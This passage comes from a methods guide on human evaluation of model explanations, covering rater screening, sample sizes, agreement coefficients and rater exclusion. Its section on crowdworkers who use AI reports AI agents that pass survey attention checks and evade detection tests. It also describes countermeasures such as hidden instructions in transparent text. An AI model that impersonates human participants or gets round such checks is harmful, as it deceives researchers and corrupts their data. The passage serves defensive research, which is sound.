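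Raters then try some practice items and get feedback. Xing and colleagues reviewed each worker's submissions and explained any misunderstandings. Feedback also teaches raters to answer as the researchers would, which helps when an item has a right answer, such as which sentence a passage supports. It is riskier for plausibility, where the researchers want to know what convinces a reader. If the researchers correct every rater who finds a bare negation convincing, the final scores will partly reflect the researchers' own opinion.

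A qualification test comes next. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which had people label quotes about COVID vaccination, used a fairly light one. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. They required English as a first language, some college education and an approval rating of at least 95%, then asked four test questions drawn from items on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. Such questions catch people who have misunderstood the task, but they do not show who will handle difficult items well.

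Xing and colleagues were stricter and disqualified workers for a single mistake on the control items. Each pilot task contained three of these items. Two had exactly one correct sentence, and the third had none because the researchers had removed it, which catches workers who always select something. A careful person who gets 90% of such items right would pass all three with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%, so the test would reject more than a quarter of these people. Someone who gets half of them right would pass 12.5% of the time. Losing good raters matters little when thousands of workers are available, but the test would be a poor way to select specialists who are hard to replace, such as cardiologists.

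A pilot runs the whole task with a small number of items, which can expose unclear instructions, a confusing interface or an unrealistic time estimate before the researchers spend most of their budget. Xing and colleagues ran nine pilots, mainly to find enough qualified workers. They paid $1 per task, plus $1.70 for passing the control items. A task took about seven minutes, so a worker who failed them earned roughly $8.60 an hour. Full pay works out at about $23 an hour, although the paper reports $15.

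For the main round, the researchers recruited 68 raters, and five judged each claim. They used new control items, so that workers could not reuse answers from the pilots, and removed anyone whose accuracy was below 70%. They paid everyone, whether or not they passed. GPT-4's explanations did best, scoring 0.74 out of 1 for how well workers recovered the missing citations. The workers checked only one randomly chosen passage per explanation, because checking every citation would have taken too much labour.

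Ruan and colleagues kept supervising their raters after the test. They gave four students a batch of guidelines each day, checked the results and had a student redo the batch if accuracy was below 80%. This is practical with a few students the researchers know, but much harder with 68 people on a website.

### How many items and raters

Two kinds of chance error affect a system's mean score. The sample may contain items on which the system happens to do well or badly, and individual raters may score an explanation higher or lower than most people would. The standard error measures the typical size of the combined error. With $n$ items and $k$ different raters for each item, it is

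$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{rater}}^2}{nk}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is the standard deviation of the explanations' true scores, meaning the averages that a very large number of raters would give them. $\sigma_{\text{rater}}$ is the standard deviation of individual ratings around those true scores. Adding raters reduces only the second term, while adding items reduces both.

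Suppose both standard deviations are 0.8 on ComVE's scale from 0 to 3. For 100 items, the results are:

| Raters per item | Variance from items | Variance from raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 0.0021 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.0064 | 0.0013 | 0.088 |

Five raters cost five times as much as one but reduce the standard error by less than a quarter. With a budget for 300 ratings, researchers would get a smaller standard error, 0.065, from 300 items with one rater each than from 100 items with three. But with one rating per item, they could not see where raters disagree or notice that someone had misread an explanation. A common compromise is to use two or three raters per item and spend the rest of the money on more items.

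Given these numbers, ANA's lead of 0.02 over KaLM could easily be due to chance. With 100 items and three raters, the standard error of the difference between two systems would be about 0.13. Some of the variation between items cancels out because both systems explained the same statements, but even if all of it cancelled, the standard error would still be 0.065, more than three times the lead. The gap of 0.48 between ANA and the human writers is more than three times the larger standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 at the 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 335 items if none of the variation between items cancelled. For a difference of 0.02, they would need about 33,000.

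The formula assumes that different people rate each item. If the same few people rate everything, adding items does not cancel out a harsh rater's effect. Suppose a quarter of the raters' variance comes from differences in harshness. The standard error for 100 items would then be 0.41 with one rater, 0.25 with three and 0.20 with five. When comparing systems, researchers can avoid most of this problem by having each rater score every system equally often, because a harsh rater then lowers every system's average by the same amount.

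Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) report standard errors for a similar task in *Help Me Write a Story*. For each of eight models, three people rated each of 240 pieces of writing feedback on scales from 0 to 1. On whether the suggestions would improve the story, GPT-4 scored 0.834 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.792, each with a standard error of 0.02, so the gap could easily be chance. When a model had called a story perfect, raters also said whether they agreed. The Gemini and Gemma models called stories perfect so rarely that fewer than 20 items remained for each, and the standard errors rose to between 0.07 and 0.11. Researchers who want to report results on a narrow question therefore need to count the items it applies to.

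### What papers leave out

Readers can judge these choices only if papers describe them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main NLP conferences and one journal for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". They found 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 with usable descriptions. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 tasks, including who the raters were and whether they had any training. On the 41 papers they had labelled by hand, the model matched their final answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

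| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines complete enough to repeat the task | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Some training for raters | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Screening of crowdworkers | 24.3% | 17.9% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Whether raters received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Exact amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |

Among crowdsourced tasks, reported screening rose from about half to around 70%, based on the published counts. The overall percentage fell because it covers all tasks, and crowdsourcing became less common.

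Scoring explanations usually counts as model evaluation, which was the purpose of about half the tasks. Throughout the period, papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used people to build datasets. They more often left out how the researchers recruited, paid and trained raters, and how they controlled quality. Kunilovskaya and colleagues raise the possibility that authors sometimes do the scoring in these studies without saying so. If they do, readers can't tell that the raters weren't independent.

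Researchers may have taken steps that their papers do not report, and the keyword search probably favoured papers that describe their raters well. Requiring authors to complete a checklist may not improve reporting much. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the conferences, introduced one that covers human raters in 2022. Reporting was already improving by then, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

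### Crowdworkers who use AI

A crowdworker can paste an explanation into a chatbot and submit the score it generates. The researchers would then report a language model's output as a human rating.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. The true share could be higher, because people can miss such answers, or lower, because researchers worried about the problem were more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey. The two most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Researchers who collect only scores can't use writing style as a clue.

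AI agents can also complete a study on their own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. A typical check tells the rater to choose a particular answer. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed such checks to catch inattentive people, whereas language models reliably follow complex instructions. Control items that require judgement are harder to pass, but a capable model may pass those too.

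Westwood showed that such agents are possible but did not show that they are common. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, one researcher argues that many apparent bots are people abroad with poor English who want the money.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best measurements so far. They put 12 tests for AI into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to participants from seven online platforms. The comparison with people in person matters, because some tests that look good on paper also catch many humans. Five tests worked well:

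- typing that was unusually fast or uniform, used too few keystrokes or involved suspicious pasting;
- a "reverse shibboleth", which is a question that an AI system can answer but most people can't;
- two hidden instructions in transparent text, one asking for a particular choice and the other for particular wording;
- reCAPTCHA, a tool that looks for automated behaviour on web pages.

The table shows how many participants failed at least one of the five.

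| Source of participants | Failed |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. Mechanical Turk did by far the worst, and many of the explanation studies discussed so far recruited their raters there. The data from those studies may be fine, but a researcher who repeated them on Mechanical Turk today could get very different raters. New researchers may not be able to use it at all, since it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

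The tests caught every commercial agent that worked alone and every agent built by independent experts who had not seen the survey. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed the four it attempted, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The tests were less reliable when a person helped the agent. One agent, ChatGPT Atlas, went undetected in a third of these runs. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the tests may miss people who write their own answers and use a chatbot to improve them.

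On good platforms, people who ask a chatbot for help may be a more common problem than AI agents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but only 6.0% failed the tests for agents. Prolific now offers its own authenticity check. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the check identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems in a study and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. The study's lead author works for Prolific, and the study did not test whether the check detects people who ask a chatbot for help.

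Other precautions have less evidence behind them. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, attention checks and warnings against using AI were the most common, followed by disabling copy and paste. A warning may even give some workers the idea of using AI. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) banned AI, blocked known browser agents, flagged anyone who copied text and put three attention checks among every 30 posts. It does not claim that these measures stopped all use of AI.

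Researchers who collect only scores could also ask raters to type a short reason for some of them, so that typing behaviour can be checked. Zhang and colleagues found this to be the most effective single test. It caught all the commercial agents that worked alone and flagged none of the people who took part in person. Rashkin and colleagues had raters write their own feedback on a story before seeing the model's, to make them read the story carefully. A person could still retype a chatbot's answer. When that risk is serious, a smaller, supervised group is safer but costs more per rating.

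## Measuring how far raters agree

Researchers usually have at least two trained raters score the same items to see how far their scores match. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if different people produce similar scores, they have probably understood the guidelines in the same way. If their scores differ, either some of them are wrong or the guidelines don't suit the material.

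The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which is the share of items that two raters put in the same category. Suppose two raters mark 100 explanations as adequate or inadequate, in two invented studies:

| | Study 1: mostly adequate | Study 2: evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say adequate | 80 | 45 |
| Both say inadequate | 5 | 40 |
| Only the first rater says adequate | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater says adequate | 5 | 5 |
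| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |

Although the two pairs of raters look equally good, a second rater who marked everything adequate without reading it would match the first rater on 90 out of 100 explanations in Study 1, more than the real second rater did, but on only 55 in Study 2.

Percent agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two people who guess at random will match half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only a quarter of the time on ComVE's four-point scale. So researchers can't compare these percentages between studies with different scales.

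### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected coefficients deal with both problems by subtracting the agreement that raters would reach by chance. If $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\text{coefficient}=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

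The three best-known coefficients for two raters, S, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa, all use this formula. They also all assume that, by chance, the raters would choose independently, so the probability that both choose "adequate" is the product of their separate probabilities. They differ only in where those probabilities come from:

- S makes every category equally likely.
- Scott's pi pools the two raters and uses the overall share of each category.
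- Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own shares.

In Study 1 the first rater called 90% of the explanations adequate and the second called 85% adequate, so the pooled share is 87.5%. The expected agreement is

$$\begin{aligned}
S:&\quad 0.5^2+0.5^2=0.50\\
\pi:&\quad 0.875^2+0.125^2\approx 0.781\\
\kappa:&\quad 0.90\times0.85+0.10\times0.15=0.78
\end{aligned}$$

| Coefficient | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
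| S | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Scott's pi | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

S can't distinguish the studies because it doesn't account for how often the raters used each category. Researchers can also inflate S by adding a category that nobody uses. If Study 1 had included a "cannot tell" option that nobody chose, S would have been about 0.78 instead of 0.70 with the same ratings.

Pi and kappa are nearly identical here, as they usually are in practice. They differ more when raters have different tendencies, such as when one is lenient and the other strict. Such a pair will often disagree, so other raters might not reproduce their scores. But if both call an explanation inadequate, that is better evidence than the same verdict from two strict raters. Artstein and Poesio argue that kappa gives some credit for this stronger evidence, while pi measures how reproducible the scores are.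 They recommend pi or its relatives for researchers who want to know whether other raters would give similar scores, as most do. The difference between pi and kappa almost disappears with many raters.

### Why 85% can mean 0.32 or 0.70

In Study 1, chance accounts for 78 percentage points of agreement, and actual agreement exceeded chance by 7 of the remaining 22 points, a ratio of 0.32. In Study 2, chance accounts for 50 points, and actual agreement exceeded chance by 35 of the remaining 50, a ratio of 0.70.

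The coefficient was low in Study 1 because the raters didn't agree on which explanations were inadequate. They gave 25 "inadequate" verdicts between them, and the other rater agreed with only 10 of these, or 40%. For "adequate" verdicts the share was 91%. In Study 2 the shares were 84% for "inadequate" and 86% for "adequate". It follows from Artstein and Poesio's algebra that, with two categories, Scott's pi is the sum of these two shares minus 1. For Study 1 that is $0.40+0.91-1=0.31$.

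The two raters agreed on 85% of the explanations, but the agreement coefficient was only 0.32. This is the prevalence effect, in which a coefficient can be low even though raters nearly always match, because one category is very common. The 85% is still useful for estimating how often a second rater would match the first on similar explanations. The two raters also gave similar estimates of the share of adequate explanations, 90% and 85%. But the low coefficient matters to a reader who wants a list of the inadequate ones, because a different rater would produce quite a different list.

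The 0.32 is also imprecise because there were so few inadequate explanations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.58, compared with 0.56 to 0.84 for Study 2. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, recommends always reporting such intervals.

Some researchers consider it a fault that chance-corrected coefficients can be low when most items fall into one category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which measured agreement between language models, therefore reported percentage agreement alongside chance-corrected values. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. They argue that raters are reliable only if they can tell the categories apart, and that when nearly all items are adequate, the rare inadequate ones are the only real test of this.

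Gwet's AC1 is a popular alternative to kappa that James describes as more stable when categories are unbalanced. With two categories and a pooled share $p$, its expected agreement is $2p(1-p)$, which shrinks as the data become more unbalanced. For Study 1, AC1 is 0.81. But if the second rater had marked everything adequate without reading it, AC1 would have been 0.89 and kappa would have been 0. A high AC1 on unbalanced data is therefore weak evidence that the raters were paying attention. The best solution is to publish the full table of counts, so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they trust.

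### Rankings of translations

The choice of expected agreement also matters in real competitions. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the human rankings from a 2010 machine translation competition in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*. Raters ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each set of five gives ten pairs, and for each pair a rater can prefer the first translation, prefer the second or call it a tie.

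The organisers assumed that these three verdicts were equally likely by chance, which makes expected agreement one third and the coefficient 0.487. They called this coefficient kappa, although it was S. Bojar and colleagues pointed out that even someone clicking at random wouldn't tie a third of the pairs. With five rank labels, two translations would get the same label only a fifth of the time, and expected agreement would be 0.36. The real raters tied only 16.8% of pairs. Calculating expected agreement from their actual verdicts, as Scott's pi does, raises it to 0.374 and lowers the coefficient to 0.454.

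Bojar and colleagues accept that this difference is small. The organisers' decision to mix human translations in with the machine ones made a larger difference, because raters easily agreed that the human translations were better. Without the pairs that included a human translation, pi was only 0.403.

Agreement also fell as sentences got longer. With the human translations left out, agreement was reasonably high only for sentences of up to ten words, and the median sentence had 20. Bojar and colleagues suggested showing fewer translations at once or splitting long sentences. Raters may also agree less on longer explanations, but this evidence is indirect because the translation raters had to compare five long sentences at a time.

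The competition also repeated some comparisons to check whether raters agreed with their own earlier verdicts. This within-rater agreement was 0.633 under the uniform assumption and 0.609 under Scott's pi. In percentage terms, raters repeated their own verdict about 76% of the time, while two different raters agreed about 66% of the time. Much of the disagreement between raters may therefore have come from close calls and lapses of attention rather than different standards.

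Researchers who score explanations could also check whether each rater is consistent by showing them a few items twice. This separates raters who are unsure from raters who hold firm but different views, which measuring agreement between raters can't do. However, raters may remember their first answer, and a rater who consistently misreads the rubric will still give the same score both times.

### More raters and ordered scores

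When more than two people rate each item, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. It counts how many pairs of raters agree on each item. If $n$ people rate item $i$ and $n_{ij}$ of them choose category $j$, the agreement on that item is

$$P_i=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

Fleiss' kappa scores each item by the share of rater pairs that agree. If two raters call an explanation adequate and a third calls it inadequate, the explanation scores $\tfrac13$, because one of the three pairs agrees. The observed agreement is the average score over all items. The expected agreement is calculated from the share of ratings in each category, pooled across raters, so despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa.

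Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item, and it treats all disagreements as equally bad. Both are drawbacks for explanations. In this invented example, three raters use ComVE's scale from 0 to 3, and one of them skipped an item:

| Explanation | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The raters clearly agree on which explanations are good, and they never differ by more than a point. Krippendorff's alpha can take account of this because it measures the size of disagreements:

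$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same explanation, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two ratings in the table. The researcher chooses how to define distance, and for numerical scores often uses the squared difference, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

For explanation 1 the three pairs of ratings have squared differences of 0, 1 and 1, which average $\tfrac23$. Explanations 2 and 4 have the same average, and explanation 3 has an average of 0. Each explanation counts in proportion to its number of ratings, so the missing score causes no difficulty. (An explanation with only one rating would drop out, since it has no pairs.) With 11 ratings in total,

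$$D_o=\frac{3\cdot\frac23+3\cdot\frac23+2\cdot 0+3\cdot\frac23}{11}\approx 0.55$$

The 11 ratings form 55 pairs, whose squared differences average 2.73. Alpha is therefore $1-0.55/2.73=0.80$.

If the distance is instead 1 for any mismatch and 0 for a match, alpha for the same table is 0.32. Krippendorff also defined an ordinal distance, which assumes only that the scores have an order and measures the gap between two scores by how many ratings fall within it. With this distance, alpha is 0.73. Readers can't interpret a reported alpha unless the paper names the distance.

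*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure for this kind of work. Alpha handles any number of raters and several types of scale. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit when ratings are close, but it works for only two raters. Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that when two raters label everything, alpha is closer to Scott's pi than to Cohen's kappa, although James describes it as equal to Cohen's kappa.

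### Agreement in studies of explanations

Published values for rater agreement on explanations are mostly low. In *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2020), raters compared explanations of ComVE statements. In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (Li, Alshomary and Muresan, 2024), raters ranked two kinds of GPT-4 reply against the real replies of experts explaining scientific topics to students. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026), raters scored model-written justifications for verdicts on German claims. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) used new raters to repeat part of Atanasova and colleagues' study of PolitiFact explanations.

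| Study | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Five raters chose between two explanations or called a tie | Fleiss' kappa: informativeness 0.43, reasonability 0.43, fluency 0.25 |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Three raters ranked three explanations | Alpha: overall 0.32, coverage 0.26, non-redundancy 0.18, non-contradiction −0.10 |
| Loakman and Lin | Three raters ranked the same explanations | Alpha: coverage 0.35 |
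| Li and colleagues | Three raters ranked three replies | 0.17 for all three raters, 0.42 for the closest pair |
| Hüsünbeyi and colleagues | Two raters scored justifications from 0 to 10 | Alpha: correctness 0.42, completeness 0.11, coherence −0.04 |

One reason the researchers give for low agreement is that the explanations were too similar to tell apart. Ji and colleagues attribute their low figure for fluency to GPT-2, one of the systems they compared with their own, which already wrote fluent sentences and so left raters little to choose between. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that differences of only one rank, and some raters' tendency to give ties, lowered their values. This is plausible for coverage but less convincing for non-contradiction, where one rater seems to have understood the definition differently from the other two.

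Li and colleagues attribute disagreement between raters to differences in how people like to have things explained. If they are right, better guidelines would increase agreement only by telling raters which preferences to adopt.

Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of the scores. For coherence, the two raters' scores were within one point of each other for 92% of claims, yet alpha was slightly negative. Alpha can be low even when raters' scores are close, because it depends on how large their differences are relative to the spread of all the scores. For example, if one rater gives four justifications 9, 9.5, 9 and 9.5, and the other gives them 9.5, 9, 9.5 and 9, the raters differ by only half a point each time. Alpha is still −0.75, because whenever one rater gives the higher score, the other gives the lower one. If such small differences were random, alpha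 would be close to 0.

The researchers conclude that their raters had no large disagreements, and they report an AC2 of 0.82 for coherence (AC2 is the version of Gwet's agreement measure for ordered scores). The conclusion is fair, but two raters who gave every justification a 9 out of habit would have had no disagreements at all and an even higher AC2. The study seems to have included few incoherent justifications, so it can't show whether the raters would have noticed one. The researchers also averaged each rater's scores for the three models before measuring agreement, so the figures don't show whether the raters agreed on which model was best.

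Low agreement on individual explanations doesn't always make a comparison of systems unreliable. Loakman and Lin's three raters were doctoral students, and their alpha for coverage was only 0.35. Even so, they put the three sources in the same order as the original raters: human summaries first, then the system trained both to select sentences and to predict verdicts, then the system trained only to select. One student ranked the jointly trained system above the human summaries, but all six raters across the two studies preferred it to the selection-only system. Much of the disagreement about individual explanations cancelled out in each source's average, which came from 120 rankings.

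This works only if the disagreements are random. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label in writing. Agreement on the labels was low, with kappa between 0.31 and 0.41 for any two of the four people. Some of the variation was habit, since one person chose "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". They also had stable habits in how they wrote their explanations. A program that guessed who had written an explanation was right 57% of the time from a single example and 96% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% for random guessing.

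These people were writing explanations, not scoring them, but raters may well have similar habits. If so, researchers would need more raters, because adding items alone would not cancel out those habits.

### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often compare their coefficient with a threshold, usually 0.4, 0.67 or 0.8. The first comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, who gave names to ranges of kappa:

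| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". They offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes by likelihood of multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans, with kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. The paper gives no evidence that 0.4 is enough for any particular purpose.

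The other two thresholds come from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts such as news reports into categories. Artstein and Poesio trace them to a 1980 book by Klaus Krippendorff, the inventor of alpha. Jean Carletta brought them into computational linguistics in an influential 1996 article, as a rule that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Krippendorff's original wording was much more cautious, and by 2004 he considered even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". In a 2002 textbook, Kimberly Neuendorf concluded that only a threshold of 0.9 would satisfy everyone.

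Papers on language models apply these rules loosely. Atanasova and colleagues describe values between 0.67 and 0.8 as "significant", but the rule has nothing to do with statistical significance. Even a very low alpha can be significantly above zero if there are enough items. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) calls an alpha of 0.25 "fair", which fits Landis and Koch's labels, but Krippendorff wouldn't draw even a tentative conclusion from an alpha that low. Chen and colleagues call kappas of 0.31 to 0.41 moderate, although most of that range is only fair on Landis and Koch's scale. A recent textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), sets the threshold for acceptable agreement at 0.6.

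A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the prevalence effect. The raters in the two invented studies agreed equally often, but one pair's agreement would count as "fair" and the other's as "substantial". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, gives the better advice that the level of agreement that researchers need depends on how they will use the ratings.

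For example, a researcher who wants to compare two systems will use averages over several raters, and averages are more reliable than single ratings. If $r$ is the reliability of one rating and the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula uses the reliability of one rating to estimate the reliability of an average of several. A reliability of 0.35 for one rating becomes 0.62 for an average of three and 0.84 for an average of ten. An alpha of 0.35 may therefore be acceptable in a study that averages the scores of ten raters per explanation, but it would be a serious problem if a single rater decided which explanations were safe to show to patients.

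### When raters agree and are wrong

High agreement doesn't prove that the scores are correct. Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 explanations contain a factual error, and errors are as common in polished writing as in clumsy writing. Two raters who don't check facts and mark only the polished explanations as adequate will agree almost perfectly but be wrong about half the explanations.

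Length can have a similar effect. When Li and colleagues asked their raters for reasons, the most common complaint about one kind of GPT-4 reply was that it was too long, though these replies averaged only ten words more than the other kind. Shorter replies may be better for students, but the study didn't test whether anyone learned more from them. If all the raters simply dislike long answers, their agreement rises and the system with longer answers scores lower. Raters in another study might share the opposite bias and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Averaging over more raters can't remove a bias they all share, and the Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters make different mistakes.

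Researchers can test whether raters share a bias toward long or fluent explanations. They can include two versions of the same explanation, one padded with extra words, or plant an error in a fluent explanation. If the raters all prefer the padded version or miss the error, their agreement may reflect a shared bias rather than the quality of the explanations.

A low kappa doesn't prove that scores are wrong. If 95% of explanations are adequate, two raters who each pick 95% of them at random to label adequate would both be right about 86% of the time, with an expected kappa of 0.

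Raters can also reach high agreement that other raters would not reproduce. Krippendorff's rules, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, require at least three raters who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Raters who discuss difficult items and settle on an answer will agree more, but nobody else could reproduce their scores from the instructions. The same goes for researchers who have worked together for years, since they may agree because they know what the study is for. Removing raters who disagree with the rest will also raise agreement, even when the person removed was the only one who had spotted the errors.

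## Excluding unreliable raters

When agreement is low, researchers often exclude some raters and analyse the remaining scores. They are clearly right to exclude a person who clicked without reading, because those scores carry no information about the explanations. But a careful rater who was the only one to notice an error also disagrees with everyone else. Excluding both people may increase agreement while making the scores less accurate.

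### Grounds for exclusion

Researchers use at least six grounds for exclusion, and each can also catch someone careful. The examples are invented.

| Ground | Example | Careful raters it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attention check | Ignores the instruction "choose 2 for this item" | Someone whose attention slipped once in an hour |
| Errors on control items | Gives full marks to an explanation with a planted falsehood | Someone who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge |
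| Identical scores throughout | Gives every explanation a 3 | Someone who saw explanations of similar quality |
| Implausible speed | Scores a 100-word explanation in four seconds | Few, if the limit is generous |
| Inconsistency with oneself | Prefers X to Y, and later Y to X | Someone who found it a close call |
| Low agreement with others | Gives 0 where the others give 3 | Someone who spotted an error the others missed |

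Low agreement is the only one of the six grounds for exclusion that depends on the other raters' scores, so a person can be excluded for it because of who else took part. None of the six is designed to catch a careful rater who favours one system.

Researchers need to use many control items. Suppose they require 70% accuracy, as Xing and colleagues did, and use ten control items. A rater whose true accuracy is 80% would fail 12% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 50% would pass 17% of the time. With 20 control items, these figures fall to 9% and 6%.

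Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a 100-word explanation takes about 25 seconds to read, and a score given after four seconds almost certainly came from someone who hadn't read it. Slow times mean little, since a rater may have left the page open during a break. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* checked raters' times every few batches. Its three raters took about five minutes to score seven explanations.

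Identical scores are suspicious only if the explanations differ in quality. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will score. The explanations used arrows rather than free text to show how features such as the distance to the goal raised or lowered the prediction. Each participant rated 30 explanations from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed anyone who gave all 30 the same score, usually a 3. This rule is reasonable with 30 varied explanations and five possible scores. But if raters judge only ten explanations as adequate or inadequate, drawn from a set in which 95% are adequate, a rater who makes no mistakes has about a 60% chance of giving ten identical answers.

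Stradiotti and colleagues also removed two people who never marked a feature as wrongly used, although the question was optional. A rater who thought the explanations were good would also have left it blank, so this rule tends to remove lenient raters.

Researchers can test whether raters are consistent by asking them the same question in two ways. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proposed asking each rater for the percentage chance that system X is a better writer than system Y, and then for the chance that Y is better than X. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the researchers allow for some noise and exclude only raters whose total exceeds 110%. When a study compares several systems, they exclude a rater whose total exceeds 110% for any pair.

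This test needs no answer key, which is useful because, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge, insincere raters are harder to identify when the task is a matter of preference. But it works in only one direction, excluding a rater who answers 70% and 60% while keeping one who answers 20% and 30%, though the second pair makes even less sense. The test also gets stricter as systems are added. Five systems make ten pairs, so a careful rater with a 3% chance of slipping on each pair has a 26% chance of being excluded.

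### Leaving one rater out

To find raters who disagree with the rest, researchers often compare each person with the average of the others. In this invented example, four people score five explanations on ComVE's scale from 0 to 3:

| Explanation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The calculation for D goes as follows:

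1. Set D's scores aside and average the other three for each explanation, which gives 2.67, 2.67, 0.67, 2.67 and 0.67.
2. Take the distance between each average and D's score: 0.33, 2.67, 0.33, 2.67 and 0.33.
3. Average the distances, which gives 1.27.

The same steps give 0.60 for A, 0.47 for B and 1.00 for C. Leaving D's scores out of the average matters because they would otherwise be compared partly with themselves. With four raters, including them would reduce D's distance by a quarter, to 0.95.

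Rater D has the largest distance from the group, but almost all of it comes from explanations 2 and 4. On the other three, D is as close to the group as anyone. This pattern doesn't look like random clicking. D may have found false statements in two well-written explanations, and a researcher could check by reading them.

C's distance of 1.00 is high partly because D's two zeros pulled down the averages that C was compared with. Without D, it would be 0.70, the same as A's. A fixed cut-off of 0.9 would therefore remove both C and D if the researcher applied it once, but only D if the researcher removed D first and then recalculated.

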